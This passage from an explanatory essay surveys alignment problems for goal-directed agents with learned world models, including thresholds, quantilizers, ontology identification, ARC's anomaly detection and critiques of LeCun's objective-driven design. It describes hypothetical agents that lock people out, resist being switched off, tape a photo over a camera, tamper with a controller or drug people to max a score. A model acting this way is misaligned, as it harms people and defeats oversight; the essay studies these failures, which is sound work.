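Even an agent with a perfect distance measure can do harm. When it has shelved the mugs and is 99 percent sure they are in place, the expected distance is still 0.1. It can lower this by looking again, by installing a second camera, or by locking the kitchen so that nobody takes a mug. If the score counts only distance, each of these is worth doing, however small the gain. The agent also has a reason to stay switched on. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee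 when you're dead", and an agent that is switched off likewise can't reduce the distance.

How strongly an agent is motivated to protect its goal state depends partly on when the goal has to hold. An agent that must keep the mugs on the shelf at every moment has a reason to guard them for as long as it runs. One that needs to succeed only once has less to protect afterwards, although it may still have reason to check that it succeeded.

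Grace points out that a system can tend to bring about an outcome in many circumstances without taking every effective opportunity to do so. Only a consistent maximizer takes every such opportunity, and consistent maximization requires more computing power than any physical system has. The kitchen robot considers a few hundred short plans, none of which involves locking people out. This is a fair description of present robots, but it is less reassuring about future ones because developers select for systems that reach their goals more often, and noticing more opportunities is one way to do that.

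### Stopping at a threshold

An obvious fix is to let the agent stop trying once the expected distance is small enough, so that it has no reason to raise its chance of success by another fraction of a percent. The table again assumes a distance of 10 for failure and zero for success.

| Plan | Chance of failure | Expected distance | Acceptable at a threshold of 1? | At 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
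| Put the mugs on the shelf | 5% | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Do so and check with a second photograph | 2% | 0.2 | Yes | No |
| Lock everyone out of the house first | 0.1% | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |

At a threshold of 1, all three plans pass, and the rule does not favour the harmless ones. If someone tightened the threshold to 0.1 to get better results, only the drastic plan would pass. The threshold limits how far from its target the agent may end up, but not what it does to get there. A plan to build a second machine that maximizes the same score would also pass.

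Safety therefore depends on how the agent picks among acceptable plans. Picking the one that takes the least effort could lead it to tape a photograph over the lens, which takes very little. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, proposed in 2016, picks at random from the best-scoring share of the plans that a person might ordinarily try. If one ordinary plan in 100,000 is catastrophic and the agent draws from the best 1 percent, the chance of catastrophe is at most 100 times higher, or one in 1,000. The threshold gives no such guarantee. However, the risk accumulates over thousands of decisions, and a very capable agent loses much of its usefulness because it rarely does anything a person wouldn't have tried.

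### When the features change

An agent that keeps learning also changes its own feature space. In the earlier two-number embedding, the first number tracked mugs and the second brightness, so a finished shelf in dim light was at (4, 1). Suppose further training swaps the two numbers. The finished shelf is now at (1, 4), which is 4.2 away from the stored target. A shelf with one mug in a brighter room (brightness 4) is now at (4, 1), exactly matching the target.

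Storing the photograph instead of the embedding fixes this example, because the agent can encode the photograph again after every update. The target is then in the right place, but the states around it may have moved. If the new encoder no longer records handles, a shelf of broken mugs also ties for the best score, which the person who approved the photograph never agreed to. If the designers freeze the encoder instead, the agent either keeps planning with outdated features or learns a better model alongside them, and then something has to translate the goal from the old features to the new model.

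### Carrying a goal into a different model

In this literature, an ontology is the set of things and properties a model uses to describe the world. Ontology identification is the problem of finding what a goal stated in one ontology refers to in another. Soares gives the example of an agent trained to make diamond, which its programmers define as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. If the agent starts to model the world as protons, neutrons and electrons, its new model has no category for carbon atoms, and the agent has to work out which groups of particles are carbon atoms before its goal refers to anything.

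Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a way to do this for models with a finite number of states. The agent looks for a translation φ, where φ(t | s) is the probability that the new state s corresponds to the old state t. A good translation makes the two models agree about what follows each action. The agent then scores new states by

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U_old(t), summed over the old states t.

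If "on the shelf" scored 1 and "on the counter" scored 0 in the old model, a new state that corresponds to "on the shelf" with probability 0.7 scores 0.7.

The method doesn't require anyone to explain the new model, which is useful if humans can't understand it. But matching the two models' predictions doesn't always determine what a person would want. Suppose the new model can detect hairline cracks and the old one could not. A cracked mug on the shelf responds to pushing and lifting almost exactly as a whole one does, so the best translation maps both to "on the shelf" and both score 1. The person might well have objected to the crack if their photograph had been sharp enough to show it.

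John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) traces the difficulty to what people care about. People value things like a clean kitchen or a friend's happiness, rather than camera images or arrangements of atoms. These things are latent variables, which a person infers using their own model of the world but never observes directly. The pointers problem is to identify which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to them. Some may correspond to nothing, since people can also care about things that don't exist, such as the comfort of a household ghost.

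In the kitchen example, then, a person who approves a photograph is judging variables that aren't in it. If the robot aims for a state that the person would believe is clean, hiding the dirt would work as well as removing it. To aim for a state that is actually clean, the robot would need its own counterpart to "clean", which might be a count of bacteria, the absence of visible stains, or both.

Wentworth and others hope that different learners tend to arrive at similar concepts because the world makes some summaries more useful than others. The world models already described give this modest support, since a simple linear formula could compute an object's position from the embedding. But position is a much easier concept than cleanliness, and tracking it helps a model trained to predict images.

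### Gliders in the Game of Life

An engineer could look for the usual cause of certain observations instead of translating whole models. *Finding gliders in the game of life*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), works through this idea in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between live and dead by simple rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps.

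Imagine scientists who don't know the rules and see only two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each fires on 0.1 percent of time steps. By chance alone, A would fire and B would fire 100 steps later about 0.0001 percent of the time, but this happens 100 times as often. The scientists guess that something travels from A to B. They train a model to predict the sensor readings, and it turns out to simulate the grid internally. The model must contain gliders somewhere, but nothing in it is labeled as a glider.

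ARC proposes searching for an explanation of the surprising correlation between sensors A and B. Here, the five cells of a glider sometimes appear by chance, and if nothing blocks the glider's path, A and B fire 100 steps apart. Even a crude version of this explanation gives a rate of 0.004 percent, which is much closer to the true rate than an estimate that treats the two firings as a coincidence. The explanation can also be used to check new cases. When A and B fire, a program checks whether the five cells appeared and the path was clear. If not, something else set off the sensors.

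Another pattern, the acorn, might account for 0.01 percent of the correlation. The scientists therefore accept any explanation that covers at least 99.9 percent of the correlation in the training data, and they flag a new case if at least one of these explanations fails to cover it. An explanation that leaves out acorns still covers 99.99 percent, so they flag acorns. In the kitchen, an image of mugs on a shelf usually comes from light bouncing off the mugs. A photograph taped over the lens produces the same image without that cause, so the method would flag it too, even though its embedding is identical.

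The method also flags real gliders that come from an unusual source, such as a glider gun, because the explanation includes how gliders normally arise. With a very capable agent, these false alarms could occur in most cases, since much of what it does will be new. ARC hopes to avoid this by pointing to the latest common cause of both sensor readings, which would be the glider itself and not its origin. Another problem is that an explanation could apply to every day except today. It would cover nearly all the training data but never the new case, so the method would flag everything unless explanations were restricted further.

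ARC was unsure whether either repair would work. If they did, it thought the method could tell a real strawberry on a plate from a convincing fake, even if the plan for getting it there included a military campaign to protect a convoy carrying the last strawberry on Earth. The Game of Life example gives a better idea of what a solution would look like than of whether one exists, because the game has exact rules and a neural network's world model doesn't come with any.

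### Inferring a goal inside the world model

*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) proposes to take the goal itself from the agent's model of a person. Jeremy, Thomas and James, three participants in a training programme who worked under Wentworth, started from an earlier proposal called PreDCA and simplified it. They assume that the first general AI will resemble EfficientZero, a game-playing program that searches for good actions with a learned world model. Their design has four stages:

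1. Train a world model only to predict observations, using latent states to represent the world.
2. Find the person the AI should serve, the operator, inside that model. A program called the Agentometer and a classifier estimate which policy the operator is following.
3. Pass the estimate to a second program, the Utiliscope, which gives probabilities for the operator's utility function. The function scores sequences of latent states, so it can cover the route as well as the end.
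4. Attach a search that picks actions whose predicted consequences score well.

The third stage rests on a definition of intelligence. For a policy π and a utility function U, let q be the probability that a random policy would do at least as well as π by the standard of U. Then

g = −log₂ q,

so a policy that only one random policy in 1,024 could match has an intelligence of 10. The rule for inferring the goal multiplies a preference for simple utility functions by a preference for ones that make the operator look intelligent:

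P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) · 2^g = 2^(−K(U)) / q.

K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. The full rule also averages over the policies the operator might be following. The table applies the simplified rule to invented figures for the kitchen, where a person takes 20 actions, choosing each from four options.

| Candidate goal | Length K | Intelligence g | Weight | Probability |
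|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugs on the shelf | 10 | 20 | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 | 98.4% |
| Clear counter | 8 | 12 | 2⁴ = 16 | 1.5% |
| Exactly these 20 actions | 40 | 40 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Mugs anywhere but the shelf | 11 | about 0 | 0.0005 | about 0% |

A goal scores well if achieving it by luck would take more bits than describing it. The reversed goal in the last row was a serious candidate when only behaviour and simplicity counted. It scores badly here because it implies that the person is hopelessly incompetent, whereas the rule assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want. The design can also use all the other information about people in the world model, including predictions of what the operator would do in situations that never arise. That could distinguish "mugs on the shelf" from "mugs out of a child's reach" even if nobody installs a cupboard.

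The three tried the rule on a toy example with very few possible policies, environments and utility functions. For anything larger, the Agentometer would have to list the computations inside a neural network, and they admitted that nobody knows how to do that, even in principle.

They also raised several objections to their own proposal. A system trained as a single piece might outperform one assembled from parts, in which case nobody would build theirs, though they thought separate parts might need less data. The Agentometer might pick out something with a simpler goal and a higher g than a person, such as a chess program or evolution. PreDCA addresses this by looking only for agents that helped cause the AI to exist. If the world model's ontology is very unlike a person's, the preference for short programs favours goals that are short in that ontology but seem strange to us.

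They worried most about inner misalignment, in which a learned part of the system develops its own goals. The search needs learned shortcuts, and the world model has to simulate agents to predict them. Either the shortcuts or the simulated agents could end up controlling the whole system.

Writing the proposal made Jeremy, Thomas and James less confident in it. Jeremy had thought inner misalignment was a side issue for this kind of design, but came to see it as the main problem. Thomas concluded that an architecture like EfficientZero was unlikely to lead to general AI. James still thought separate modules might make alignment easier, but expected less benefit than before. James also wanted more experiments and better-founded priors.

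A reader's comment also pointed out that an agent may fail to ask what a person wants if it judges every outcome by its present estimate of what they want. In a kitchen version of this problem, a robot thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the person wants the old mugs thrown away. Throwing them away is worth 100 if the person wants that and −100 if not, and keeping them is worth 0, so throwing them away has an expected value of 20. Asking first and then doing what the person wants has an expected value of 0.6 · 100 = 60, so the robot should ask. But if it judges every outcome by its present estimate, throwing the mugs away after a "yes" still counts as only 20, and asking is worth 0.6 · 20 = 12. The robot therefore throws them away without asking. To avoid this, its goal has to be what the person wants, with its estimate serving only as evidence about that.

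### LeCun's objective-driven AI

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has proposed the best-known architecture of this type. According to his slides for a talk (LeCun, 2023), it has a world model, a perception module that estimates the current state, a cost module that computes "discomfort", an actor that searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost, a short-term memory that stores states and costs, and a configurator that sets up the other modules for the task.

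In outline, the actor chooses actions to minimize

Σ [C_task(ẑₜ) + w₁ · C₁(ẑₜ) + w₂ · C₂(ẑₜ) + …]

over the predicted latent states ẑₜ. C_task could be the distance to a goal image, as it is in V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel. The other terms are guardrails with weights w. Part of the cost module, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired, and neither learning nor outside interference may change it. A trainable critic learns to predict how much intrinsic cost lies ahead.

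LeCun argues that this makes AI safe by construction. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design" and contrasted them with language models, which depend on fine-tuning. In August 2025 he responded to Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion of giving AI something like maternal instincts. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* reports his reply that AI systems should be able to act only towards the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails, of which he considered submission to humans and empathy essential. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists some of his simpler guardrails, such as not swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

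The design does have an advantage over a single trained network. A reader commenting under the LessWrong post *Yann LeCun A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* notes that a separate, hard-wired cost module would make it much easier to see what the system is trying to do. The reader also calls specifying those costs a big open question.

If the planner minimizes a weighted sum of danger and distance from the target, a plan that brings the mugs 6 units closer and adds 4 units of danger, after weighting, still lowers the total. A hard limit on danger prevents this trade, but the planner can apply the limit only to the states it predicts, as described by the features it has learned.

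### Byrnes's criticism and the replies

Byrnes argues that the architecture might lead to safe AI if somebody solved a hard problem that LeCun covers in a few sentences. LeCun suggests intrinsic costs for pain, hunger and curiosity. An agent that dislikes a low battery has a reason to make sure people can't refuse to recharge it, and a curious one has a reason to escape the control of people who might bore it. Removing these drives wouldn't be enough, because almost any other aim, such as designing a better solar cell, gives the agent similar reasons to seek control. The agent may also need curiosity to learn at all.

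The paper's other drives are supposed to make the agent kind, for example by lowering the cost when people nearby are happy. Byrnes had to guess how that would work. He supposed that people would rate video frames from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is with people and interacting with them, whether they seem joyful, whether they are praising it and whether anyone is in pain. A network would learn to predict the combined score, and the designers would freeze it inside the cost module. An agent could then score close to the maximum by strapping people into beds and giving them a constant supply of heroin, which they would thank it for.

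He doesn't claim that the agent would do exactly this, but he worries that it might exploit the frozen network. It might find, for instance, that certain textures in an edited film of happy people produce an extremely high score. The critic is a second source of error, because it has to estimate the cost of plans unlike anything it was trained on. This is the same problem as the ties at the top, except that no approved example sits at the maximum of a kindness score of this kind.

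Byrnes accepts that people are sometimes kind, so some arrangement of drives must work in principle. He considers this weak evidence that engineers can find such an arrangement, because kindness might depend on growing up with a human body among other humans. He wants the question settled before the rest of the programme goes ahead.

LeCun does not seem to have answered the post, but others did. One commenter pointed out that the cost module would read the world model's latent variables rather than raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might help the score carry over to new situations. But people would then have to label states described in the AI's own terms, and those terms keep changing while the cost module stays fixed. Another commenter suggested making the world model learn so slowly, perhaps changing little over five years, that the cost module, the tools for interpreting it and people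 themselves could keep up. That would avoid the problem of changing terms, but the agent would take years to adopt a new concept.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) proposes an "altruism controller", which records how much social and self-interested costs normally contribute to each kind of plan. If battery power influences a plan for a whole day far more than usual, the controller makes the agent plan again. The post concedes that the controller could fail and that the agent could tamper with it. It also suggests training parts of the critic to judge whether plans respect ethics, physics and other disciplines. Byrnes replied that he wouldn't know what code to write for this even if only one person's opinions counted.

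### Statements and tests since 2025

LeCun has since left Meta. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) lists him as executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs and a professor at New York University. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about recent incidents, such as OpenAI's agents hacking the AI company Hugging Face in July. LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain such software. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. That may well be true, but an agent that tapes a photograph over its lens is also doing exactly what it was asked to do, and a better sandbox would limit the damage without changing the goal.

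On October 12, Yann LeCun told a meeting in Seoul that AI taking over the world was science fiction. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports him saying that AI development is safer than building jets if proper safety standards are in place, and that AI advances too gradually for a superhuman system to appear suddenly. The comparison with jets supports his case only if engineers can find the faults in testing, as they do with aircraft, and a flaw that an agent's own search leads it to is harder to test for than metal fatigue.

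At the same meeting, LeCun said that future objective-driven systems could assess safety constraints before acting. He conceded that building this ability is not simple, but he still regards it as a problem that engineering can solve (金融界, *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制*, 2026).

Researchers have begun to test a related idea on language-model agents. *SafePred* (2026) adds a model that predicts the consequences of an action before an agent carries it out on a computer. This detected long-term risks better than checks that consider only the current step, but the model's reasoning and the written safety policy limited how well it worked. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that relying more heavily on predictions did not steadily improve safety. The benefit varied with the model and the environment, and the checks used far more computation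 and could reduce the number of tasks completed.

These agents don't have LeCun's architecture. V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel come closer to it, but they have no guardrail costs to test.
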